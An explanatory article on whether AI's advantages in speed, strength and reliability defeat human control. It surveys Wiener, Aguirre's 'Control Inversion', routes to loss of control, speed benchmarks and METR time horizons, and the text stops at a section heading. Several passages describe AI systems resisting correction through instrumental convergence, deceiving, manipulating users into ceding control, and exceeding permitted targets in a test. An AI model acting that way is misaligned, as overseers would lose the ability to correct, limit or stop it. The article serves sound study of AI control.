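# Does machines' advantage in speed and strength mean humans cannot keep control over AI?

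## What is the argument from capability asymmetry, and what does it mean by control?

The argument from capability asymmetry is the view that humans cannot keep control over artificial intelligence (AI) because machines outperform them by too much. A capability asymmetry is a lasting difference between humans and AI systems in speed, strength, reliability or quality of decisions. Machines have long had some of these advantages. Cranes lift more than any crew, and a computer finishes millions of steps while its user reads one line. AI extends the advantage to planning and judgement, and proponents conclude that humans will therefore be unable to direct, correct or stop AI systems.

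Many current versions of the argument concern AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems, for example by writing and running software or placing orders. The more far-reaching versions concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Both raise the question of alignment, the degree to which a system's goals match those its overseers intend. Writers often confuse alignment with control, and a good part of the dispute depends on distinguishing them.

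### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), disputed the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, and that people can therefore always intervene in what it does. This belief had suited an earlier age better. According to Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004), Wiener contrasted the industrial machines known to Samuel Butler, a Victorian novelist who had imagined machines ruling people, with the machines of 1960, which had some capacity for thinking and communication.

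Wiener's argument applies even if machines are no more intelligent than their makers. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster and more precisely than people, so a person may not understand how a machine did its work until long after it has finished. People can still criticize the machine's actions in theory, but too late to change anything. Wiener compared this to a driver whose car may hit a wall before he has had time to see it and react.

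To keep control of a machine, a person needs both the power to stop it and the knowledge of when to do so. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because they receive no reliable signals about the position of their limbs. Similarly, the owner of a fast machine may have a working switch but not learn in time that they should press it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is neither clever nor fast by a computer's standards, but it still ruins its owner because unsold bottles accumulate faster than the owner learns about them.

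Wiener drew a narrower conclusion than later writers have. He argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, because its action is "so fast and irrevocable", they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. People would then have to exercise control before the task begins rather than during it. He worries most about actions that are both fast and irrevocable, and much less about fast actions that people can reverse later.

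Wiener's evidence included a checkers program that learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel, after ten to twenty hours of play. Samuel, an engineer at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. He argued that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will", and that any intentions it seems to show are those of its programmer or follow from them by rules the programmer specified (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and thought that computers had done a great deal of good.

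Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about whether machines have a will than this exchange suggests. Samuel quoted a 1952 paper in which Wiener attributed the danger of machines to human stupidity and denied that they had any independent will. The bottle factory of 1960 has no will either; it carries out its owner's instruction exactly. Samuel's reply therefore doesn't answer the point about timing. It does expose a gap in a different story, in which machines turn on their makers, because anyone who tells that story has to explain where the machines' opposing purpose comes from. But Samuel's explanation of why there could be no such purpose doesn't fit modern AI systems, because developers now train a system on data and then test what it has learned, instead of specifying its behaviour rule by rule.

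### Two modern versions: speed and inferiority

AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about the long-term effects of AI, has set out both strands of Wiener's worry as numbered premises. Its pages concern existential risk, or x-risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future, so each argument runs on past loss of control to a bad outcome. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a page from 2024, has four steps:

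1. Progress in AI may bring very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Rapid change weakens human control, because people need time to notice problems, foresee them, understand them and choose a response.
3. Events could become so fast that people play almost no part in them.
4. A future that people have no continuing part in choosing will probably be bad by human standards.

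Someone who wants to know only whether humans can keep control may stop at step 3, since step 4 is a claim about values. The argument up to that point depends mostly on step 2, which is plausible but incomplete. The most relevant objection to step 2 on the same page is that AI will probably also speed up the detection of problems and the response to them. If it does, the absolute pace of events matters less than how fast trouble develops compared with how fast people, with whatever tools they have, can deal with it. The page's other objections have less to do with control. It is unclear, for instance, that AI will accelerate progress more than other technologies did, or that deliberate steering has had much to do with civilisation's survival so far.

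"Speed" covers four things in this argument. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, new AI systems may arrive faster than comparable earlier technologies did, AI may produce other technologies such as weapons faster, and society may change faster as a result. The first is a concern for an engineer who has to stop a system in time. The other three are problems for a legislature, and a machine with a perfect stop button could still contribute to them. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the legislature's difficulty: if little time passes between the first serious warning incidents and the arrival of highly capable agents, the incidents will have little chance to change anybody's decisions.

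The companion page, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, starts from the quality of decisions, though it allows that cheapness or speed would do as well:

1. AI systems will become much better than humans at making decisions.
2. People will therefore assign most decisions to AI systems wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will also be able to take decisions that nobody assigned to them, because better decision-making lets them manipulate situations.
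4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans lose control of the future.
5. A future outside human control will be bad by human values.

In step 2 people give decisions away, perhaps for good reasons, whereas in step 3 the AI system takes them. A critic can accept one step and deny the other, and different evidence bears on each, so it helps to treat the argument as two arguments with the same beginning and end.

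The main objection on the page is to step 4. People already own software that is far better than they are at its task and makes many "decisions" for them, and they do not generally seem to become powerless as a result. For example, a driver who follows a navigation program's route still chooses the destination. Those who endorse the argument reply that the comparison fails once machines make the higher-level decisions too. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom AI Impacts quotes, described a world in 2014 in which machines do nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines. Humans would have no obvious higher-level role in such a world unless people deliberately reserved one.

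Ajeya Cotra, another researcher on AI risk, compares the difficulty of choosing a trustworthy machine to that of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no adult ally to help judge the applicants. The child cannot tell an honest manager from a dishonest one who interviews well. The comparison fairly shows how a gap in understanding affects the weaker party. But the child is in danger only because some of the applicants are selfish and there is no trustworthy adult to ask, and neither fact follows from the difference in age.

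### Control, and how it differs from oversight

In both arguments, "control" means something like steering events. Others use the word for a switch, a chain of command or a legal power, and whether humans can keep control depends a good deal on which meaning is intended. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on the subject warn of losing control without first defining it. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must require some action, so having the sunrise as a goal does not count as controlling it.

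On this definition, people can lose control of an AI system without losing control of the things they care about, such as the food supply, and vice versa. Writers often assume that losing the first leads to losing the second, but Chin and colleagues note that it is not always clear how. Humans can also lose control without a machine gaining it. Courts that receive a flood of fake evidence made with AI lose some of their ability to reach sound verdicts, but no AI system acquires that ability. Chin and colleagues add that any claim about control must specify who has it and at what level, since a company may lose control of one product while its board still runs the business.

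Policy documents tend to use a narrower sense. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines control as the ability to oversee a system "and adjust or halt its behavior" when it acts in unwanted ways (quoted in Overman and Bayati, *The Oversight Game*, 2025). The term covers both senses if it means the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to direct, limit, correct or stop an AI system.

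Oversight is weaker than control. It means watching and judging what a system does, with or without the power to step in immediately. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish the two mainly by timing and purpose. They use "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during an action. Oversight mostly happens afterwards, or at the level of policy, to detect and repair failures and create incentives to avoid future ones. For example, an auditor who finds every error in last year's accounts has exercised good oversight but has not prevented those errors. Oversight meant to prevent a failure needs some means of control.

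Much of the popular argument from speed concerns a single arrangement, the human in the loop, in which a system may not act until a person approves. Manheim and Homewood are sceptical of this arrangement. If the person's job is to approve a decision that the system has in effect already made, the approval lends "a veneer of human oversight" to an automatic process. But they also describe machines that run far too fast for anyone to watch and that engineers control without difficulty, such as the pump that feeds fuel to an engine. Its designers work out the permissible limits beforehand and build them in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) extends this idea to society, suggesting that as automation spreads, human agency may depend less on approving each action and more on keeping authority over objectives, operating boundaries and the procedures for intervening.

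So a person who cannot approve every action of a fast system has not necessarily lost control of it. But the fuel pump is an easy case. Built-in limits are enough there because engineers can describe the system and every relevant situation in advance. Manheim and Homewood hold that present methods cannot produce such limits when the context changes or when nobody has restricted what the system can do. An agent with general access to the internet is much closer to that situation than to the fuel pump's.

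### Aguirre's "Control Inversion"

The fullest recent statement of the argument came in November 2025 from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, contends that superintelligent systems would be fundamentally uncontrollable, and sets out what control would require. Meaningful human control has five properties:

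- comprehensibility, so that people can understand what the system is doing;
- goal modification, the ability to change what it pursues;
- behavioural boundaries, or limits on what it may do;
- decision override, the power to reverse a particular choice;
- emergency shutdown.

The gap between humans and machines affects comprehensibility more directly than the other four, because a mind that works faster and at greater depth is harder to follow. Shutdown requires much less understanding. A person can cut the power to a machine without knowing how it works, although Wiener's point about ataxia still applies, because somebody must recognise when to do so.

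Aguirre offers three arguments that people cannot have this kind of control over a superintelligence. The first is that control is inherently adversarial, and humans lose to a faster, more strategic and more capable opponent regardless of the restraints they start with. The second is that even with perfect alignment, the difference in speed, complexity and depth of thought makes control "either impossible or meaningless". The third is that companies build AI under conditions that work against strong safeguards, even where engineers could in principle build them. These conditions include competitive races, economic pressure to delegate and the chance that systems will spread on their own.

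The paper's recurring analogy is a human chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly growing company. When the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. When the executive thinks about a question for ten minutes, the staff who asked it wait for more than a full working day. In *Import AI 435* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes the staff as well-meaning, but says they develop procedures to bypass an executive who is slow and rarely available, and shift as much authority as possible to themselves so that the company can run at its own pace. Clark found this "quite persuasive".

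The story is persuasive partly because it includes more than a difference in speed. Aguirre also names limits on information and a divergence of goals. If the staff had no wish to get ahead without the executive, the company would stop at every decision that needed a signature, and would be slow and obedient. Waiting holds the staff back more when they work fast, which gives them a motive to stop waiting, but speed does not by itself remove the executive's power to sign or refuse. The executive also, strangely, has no auditors, no board, and no deputies who work at the company's pace and report honestly. Researchers who work on scalable oversight study whether humans could have such deputies. Scalable oversight means methods that let a weaker overseer judge the work of a more capable system, often with help from other AI systems.

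The argument that humans would lose control even of a perfectly aligned AI is the most original part of the case and the most disputable. Risto Uuk, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute like Aguirre, takes the opposite view with Koivula and other colleagues in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). They hold that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary. On their view, a perfectly aligned system remains controllable, and safety measures might keep an unaligned one under control. The disagreement is largely about what "control" means. A perfectly aligned superintelligence gives its owners a great deal of control if the word means reliably getting what they set out to get, but they may have none, however well things turn out, if it also requires understanding the system.

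Political theory offers a reason to care about that second sense. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, observes that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly equal minds. Legislatures can delegate powers to a central bank, for example, because they can monitor the bank, judge its performance and take the powers back. A superintelligent agent could reverse this relation, because it would understand the legislature far better than the legislature understood it. Rost also cites the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever somebody has an unchecked capacity to interfere with them, even if it is never used. By that standard, even a perfectly benevolent machine ruler dominates its subjects. Rost's analysis shows what people would lose if machines held governing authority, but leaves open whether people must accept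 such an arrangement.

Aguirre allows that control might be possible in theory through formally verified systems, whose behaviour engineers have proved mathematically, if developers took extreme care and expanded capability gradually. That would need a near-complete reversal of current priorities, so the conclusion is a forecast about the present course of development, which depends on what companies and governments do. Roman Yampolskiy (2022) had earlier argued for a more general conclusion, that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". This claim is only about full control, and one of Yampolskiy's examples, which Uuk and colleagues recount, is the order "Disobey me", which no system can carry out completely. A very stupid machine would fail too, so the example cannot show that a gap in ability causes the failure.

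### Three routes to the same conclusion

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) divides loss of control into two kinds. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by evading or resisting correction. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Overman and Bayati attribute the passive kind to unwarranted trust in the system and to decisions too numerous or complex for people to check.

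Those two sources need to be separated because a person who cannot keep up is in a different position from one who has stopped trying. This gives three ways humans might lose control, and the argument for each needs its own premises.

| Route | What the capability gap supplies | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition: an AI system works against human control and wins | An advantage in planning, deception and speed once there is a contest | A conflict of goals, and access to the systems and resources that decide the contest |
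| Outrunning: the damage is complete before people can respond, though nobody intends it | Action faster than people can notice, decide and act | Damage that nobody can undo, and the absence of limits or brakes set in advance |
| Handover: people pass decisions to AI and stop steering | A reason to delegate, since the machine decides better, faster or more cheaply | Competition or habit that discourages checking, and the loss of any practical way to take decisions back |

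Samuel's 1960 challenge still has force when loss of control is supposed to come from AI opposing people, because a faster and cleverer machine has no reason to oppose them unless its aims conflict with theirs. The usual answer has two stages. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues first that developers should not expect to get an AI system's goals exactly right at the first attempt, and then that a smart system would not, by default, let them change those goals afterwards. The second stage relies on an idea known as instrumental convergence. As Uuk and colleagues explain it, a sufficiently goal-directed agent will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because doing so helps with almost any objective. Greater capability can make such resistance more effective.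 The claim that the system's goals will differ from what developers wanted is a separate premise, and it has to be supported by research on how training shapes goals.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed the experimental evidence for this route, assessing 19 studies of eight properties that an AI system would need, or that would help it, to escape control. These include strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Their overall verdict is "weakly plausible", a judgement about the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Deception had the broadest support, with several independent demonstrations, while two studies of self-copying gave conflicting evidence. No study gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict is a poor guide to the agents of late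 2026. Uuk and colleagues also stress that weak evidence at one level of capability puts no upper limit on the danger at a higher one.

A hostile and brilliant system also needs a means of acting. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that the immediate danger depends mainly on how much control an AI system has over critical infrastructure, and only secondarily on how intelligent it is. In the paper's simulation, the advantage of extra intelligence was sharply reduced by chokepoints, which are steps that cannot proceed without an authorisation or a physical resource held by someone else. This result depends on the assumption that the chokepoints hold. Richard Ngo, a researcher quoted by AI Impacts, describes how they might fail if AI personal assistants misled and emotionally manipulated their users until people had handed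 them effective control of large organisations.

A machine can outrun its controller without being hostile, as Wiener's car outruns its driver. Speed matters more on this route to losing control than on the others. It is also the route engineers know best how to block, by setting limits beforehand or fitting a brake as fast as the machine. They block it less well when the task is open-ended, for the reason Manheim and Homewood give. How much faster AI systems are, and how slow a controller can be without losing control, are questions for measurement and control theory.

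Wiener also recognized handover, in which people give up control through their own conduct. When *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report, asked him whether machines might get the upper hand, he answered that the danger is "essentially intellectual laziness". His 1960 paper gives the example of a learned Greek slave who belonged to a less intelligent Roman and must often have dominated his master's actions while legally remaining his property. Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a contemporary version of the argument. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes it, people may keep their nominal authority but lose their real influence through ordinary competition, without a misaligned act by any machine. An earlier essay by Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human*, lists as separate predictions that humans will lose control of AI and that they will lose "(or cede)" control to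 it. For handover, the decisive question is whether those who delegated a power can still judge how it is used and take it back, which Rost asks about central banks.

The routes also differ in how hard it is to recover from them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades loss of control as deviation, bounded or strict. Uuk and colleagues explain that the grades combine how severe the harm is with how hard it is to interrupt. A deviation is minor and brief, a bounded loss does serious harm that people can still end, and a strict loss is both grave and lasting. Only the far end of this scale meets the definition in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts. Under that definition, systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". A system that outruns people can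 do grave damage in minutes, but they can still switch it off and rebuild if the damage is repairable. A system that resists correction is harder to recover from, as Uuk and colleagues point out, because it also uses any advantage in speed or planning against the recovery.

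## How large are the gaps in speed, strength and reliability?

The largest commonly used figure for the speed gap is ten million, which is a processor's clock rate divided by a neuron's firing rate. A modern processor runs at about one gigahertz, or a billion cycles per second, while a neuron can fire about a hundred times per second. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has used the figure to explain AI risk to newcomers. Critch shows them a slow-motion film of people hardly moving at a railway station and asks them to imagine a year in which AI systems everywhere make decisions ten million times faster than humans. The film probably slows motion only about 26 times, judging by the camera's frame rate.

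The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, says in *The Problem* that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. This figure compares only components, and MIRI concedes that computers use far more energy than brains. Without relying on the figure, MIRI also points out that AI systems already produce prose and code orders of magnitude faster than people do, and it sees no reason for this advantage to vanish once AI can do everything the smartest humans can.

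The ratio also depends heavily on which neurons one counts. The fastest fire about a thousand times per second and many others only about once, so the ratio can be anywhere from a million to a billion.

### Why clock speed is the wrong measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, once made clock speed a main reason for expecting computers to outdo brains, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, recalls that debate and objects that a chip does nothing useful in a single cycle. Erdil, a researcher who studies trends in AI, works out instead how long a language model needs to produce one token, the unit of text it reads or writes, which is about three quarters of an English word:

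1. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for AI, waits about 30 cycles for data from its nearest memory and 200 to 350 cycles for data from the next nearest.
2. Because of such delays, NVIDIA's A100 chip needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a model's work. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.
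3. A typical large model has about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to happen one after the other. That makes 200 steps of 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds.
4. Each pass through the layers yields one token, so the model can produce about 50 tokens per second in sequence.

Twenty milliseconds is twenty million cycles of a one-gigahertz clock. The whole ten-million-fold advantage has gone before the model has produced a single word.

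Erdil also compared total computing power. A common estimate is that the brain performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, roughly as many as NVIDIA's H100 chip, while using 20 watts to the chip's 700. That much computing power could run a large language model from 2024 at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. Erdil concluded that the models of that year did not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense, though they were much better at doing many things at once.

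Several readers disagreed, some with good arguments. One pointed out that the objection applies to brains as well, since nobody has a useful thought in the time a neuron takes to fire once. Another noted that 50 tokens per second is about five lines of code per second, or 18,000 lines per hour, which is at least a hundred times what a programmer writes unaided. Erdil answered that a fair comparison has to hold the quality of the work constant, because a model can generate random tokens very fast but slows down as the demands on it rise. For example, chess programs of 1997 running on an ordinary computer could match the best human players only if they had far more time.

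An engineer who works on AI chips argued that special hardware could run a model about a million times faster than a brain by giving every connection in the network its own circuit. For a model the size of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, that would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Erdil replied that signals would have to travel long distances. A single chip with 10^15 such circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and the speed of light would limit its clock to roughly 300 kilohertz. Dividing the machine into thousands of chips would keep each chip's clock fast, but signals would still have to travel far between chips. The engineer also doubted that anyone would build it, because slower hardware shared by many users earns more for the same money.

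The two sides ended the exchange closer than they sounded. Erdil accepted that AI systems can think faster than people and rejected only the figure of seven orders of magnitude. One of the more confident critics expected future systems to do a company founder's whole job 10 to 100 times faster than a person, except where they had to wait for somebody else. That gap is still very large, but it is one people can measure, and by late 2026 they had plenty to measure.

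### Speeds measured in 2026

Erdil's limit of 50 tokens per second applied to standard chips in 2024 and has since been exceeded. In August 2026, OpenAI began offering selected customers its model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, as much as 14 times its standard speed, according to the company's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). The service runs on Cerebras chips, which avoid much of the waiting in Erdil's calculation. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) claims that the extra speed does not reduce quality. If so, customers no longer have to choose between speed and quality at this level, although they may have to again with the next, larger model.

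At three quarters of a word per token, 750 tokens per second is about 560 words per second, or 34,000 words per minute. An adult reads about 240 words per minute, so the model writes some 140 times faster than a person can read. It would write an 80,000-word novel in under two and a half minutes, and a person would need five and a half hours to read it. The standard service runs at roughly one fourteenth of the top rate, which is still about 10 times faster than a person can read.

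| System | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, median provider, May 2026 | about 43 | 1,900 | 8 |
| Erdil's estimate for GPUs, 2024 | 50 | 2,250 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at one fourteenth of its top rate | about 54 | 2,400 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, top rate, August 2026 | 750 | 34,000 | 140 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips, May 2026 | 981 | 44,000 | 184 |

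The figures for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, come from a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Cerebras ran the model 6.7 times faster than the next-fastest cloud provider that used GPUs, and 23 times faster than the median (VentureBeat, 2026). The same model can therefore be 8 or 184 times faster than a reader depending on who runs it, so the speed gap depends partly on price and hardware. GPUs have improved too. According to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra became available in October on NVIDIA's GPUs at up to eight times its standard speed. The announcement gives only the ratio, so we can't tell from it whether Astra is faster than 750 tokens per second.

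Token speed overstates how much faster an agent gets its work done, because an agent also waits for programs to run, websites to load and people to answer. Computer scientists calculate the effect with Amdahl's law. If an agent spends a fraction f of its time generating text, and that part becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. With a 14-fold increase in token speed, an agent that spends 90 per cent of its time generating text works about six times faster, and one that spends half its time generating text works about 1.9 times faster. If a task needs physical experiments, waiting can take up nearly all of the time.

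In another respect, token speed understates the gap, because a model does some of its thinking without writing anything down. *Think Fast*, a set of test tasks, measures what models can do when they must answer immediately, without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The test's creators had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. If a model correctly does half an hour of human work in three seconds, it is 600 times faster than the person on that task.

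According to the essay *Ultra Instinct*, by a roboticist at the company 1X, a leading chatbot of 2025 took about half a second to begin answering. People in conversation respond to each other five to ten times per second, and they decide where to put their hands and feet about ten times per second. So although the chatbot wrote much faster than anyone could read, it was still slow to notice an interruption.

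The delay could still shrink. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists ten ways to speed up language models, including simpler networks, shorter chains of reasoning and chips with one model built into the circuits. The essay suggests that together they could cut the time for a programming task from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10. The estimate is informed speculation, and the essay's author doubts that anyone would need complicated programs that quickly. But the conclusion that physics doesn't limit machines to the speed of human thought is hard to dispute.

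People consciously take in less information than their reading speed suggests. *Ultra Instinct* cites an estimate that people receive about a billion bits per second through their senses and consciously perceive about 10. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, so 10 bits are enough to pick one item out of 1,024. On this estimate, a person would take in about one token per second from a vocabulary of that size, compared with the model's 750. The comparison is inexact because ordinary text is predictable, so a token usually carries less than the maximum information. Still, the estimate helps explain why better screens and faster connections do little for a human supervisor, whose senses already receive about a hundred million times more information than the supervisor can consciously perceive.

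### One fast worker or many

The two kinds of speed in Erdil's article have different consequences for control. Sequential speed is how fast a single chain of thought advances, with each step depending on the one before. Parallel capacity is how many chains can run at once. A company increases sequential speed with better chips and simpler models, but it can increase parallel capacity much more easily, by renting more machines.

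In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes a biologist, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic implied. Even so, a company that runs many copies at once can do a decade of searching in less than a day without any single agent thinking especially fast.

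A database search can be split among many agents because each can examine one stretch of DNA without waiting for the others. A long proof or a negotiation is harder to divide, and 950 agents may finish it no sooner than one. When an AI thinks faster, the people trying to control it have less time to make each decision. Running more copies leaves that time unchanged but multiplies the number of decisions they have to review. Hiring more supervisors helps with the number of decisions, but it doesn't give anyone more time to act on a decision that is over in a tenth of a second.

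Erdil suggests comparing the total computation done by all people with the total done by all AI systems. Eight billion people at 10^15 operations per second each perform 8 × 10^24 operations per second, which on these figures equals the output of about eight billion H100 chips. If AI systems together did far more than that, Erdil would accept that machine thought had overtaken human thought in an important sense. One reader objected that the figure for the brain counts its internal operations, and that a computer might reach the same conclusions with much less arithmetic. If that is right, machines would overtake people well before the totals matched.

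### Strength

Machines have been stronger than people for so long that the gap in strength causes little alarm. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc sells an industrial arm that lifts 2,300 kilograms, but arms this strong are bolted to a factory floor behind a fence. Robots built to move about like people have roughly human strength. Boston Dynamics says that Atlas, the humanoid robot it put into production in 2026, lifts up to 50 kilograms, as many adults can, and runs for about four hours on a battery. At present, an AI system could exert superhuman force only through cranes, vehicles and factory equipment, so its strength depends on which of these people connect it to.

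Faster thinking doesn't make any of these machines move faster. The energy of a moving body is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, so it rises with the square of the speed. A 10-kilogram robot arm moving at one metre per second has 5 joules of energy. At 100 times the speed it would have 50,000 joules, about as much as a small car at 30 kilometres per hour. To make the same movement 100 times as fast, the motor would need a million times the power, because it would have to deliver 10,000 times the energy in a hundredth of the time. No existing motor or joint could withstand that, so an AI system that took over today's machines would have to use them at about the speeds their designers intended.

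If a military drone has to wait for a human operator to approve each shot, replacing the operator with an AI system could remove what may be the longest delay in the whole process, but the drone would not fly to its target any faster. The largest gains from fast thinking therefore come in tasks where nothing heavy has to move, such as trading, hacking and sending messages.

Speed can also make up for a lack of strength or intelligence. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* explains that an engineer designing a controller can trade speed, precision and intelligence against one another. A crude robotic hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors, because it sees which shape the person is forming and makes the winning one before the person has finished. It needs no strategy and hardly any strength. The hand wins by a few hundredths of a second, so a small lead in reaction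 time can be enough in a direct contest. That lead doesn't help the hand against a person who is free to leave or to unplug it between games.

### How reliably agents finish their work

A machine can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time job takes about 40. That gives the machine about four times as many working hours, a small advantage next to the factor of 140 for writing speed. Not getting tired or bored matters more for routine work, where a tired inspector misses problems on the thousandth item that they would have caught on the first. But AI agents still make mistakes often on long tasks.

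The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gives agents tasks that people have also attempted, mostly in software, and defines each task's length as the time a human expert takes to complete it. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a ten-hour horizon may need only twenty minutes for a task that takes an expert ten hours, but it will fail at about half of such tasks.

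The horizons have grown very fast. In early 2026 the leading model could do tasks that take a person about five hours. A successor released two and a half months later reached about 12 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra had predicted 24 hours for the end of the year. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

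The trend is more certain than any single figure. METR (2026) noted in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. Cotra's figure of 12 hours had a range of 5.3 to 66. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon of 40 hours might really be 17 or 92. Difficulty also does not rise evenly with human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours.

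Few employers would keep someone who failed half their assignments, so METR also calculates horizons for 80 per cent success, which are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) records that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, which is between a sixth and a fifth as long. If the same ratio held for the models of late 2026, one with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of about seven hours.

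People often need a success rate much higher than 80 per cent. METR's original method assumes that the chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50 per cent horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's 50 and 80 per cent horizons give a b of about 0.8. The task length for 99 per cent success is then roughly one 280th of h, or about half a minute for GPT-5 and eight or nine minutes for a model with a 40-hour horizon. These estimates are rough, because Fithian's results show that the curve is the wrong shape for short tasks. They do explain how an agent can be very impressive in a demonstration but unfit to work alone on a task that must not go wrong. Human experts also fail at some of METR's tasks, and ErnestScribbler found that counting their failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

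The gap also depends on the kind of work. Progress has been fastest in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train models intensively. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks requiring judgement that METR added in its November update. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The inferiority argument, in which people hand over decisions because machines are much better at making them, has the most support for decisions with checkable answers. It has less support for choosing what to work on and judging the results, which are closer to what "control" means. Models have improved quickly, so this difference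 may not last.

An agent can also be unreliable because it takes unauthorised actions while completing its task. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it published results from a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48 per cent of trials, and Astra did so in none. That is a large improvement within one generation of models, but a system that passes n independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n. A hundred clean trials, for example, are compatible with a rate of 3 per cent. A company that runs a million such tasks a day would need many more trials before it could expect no failures.

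### When every copy makes the same mistake

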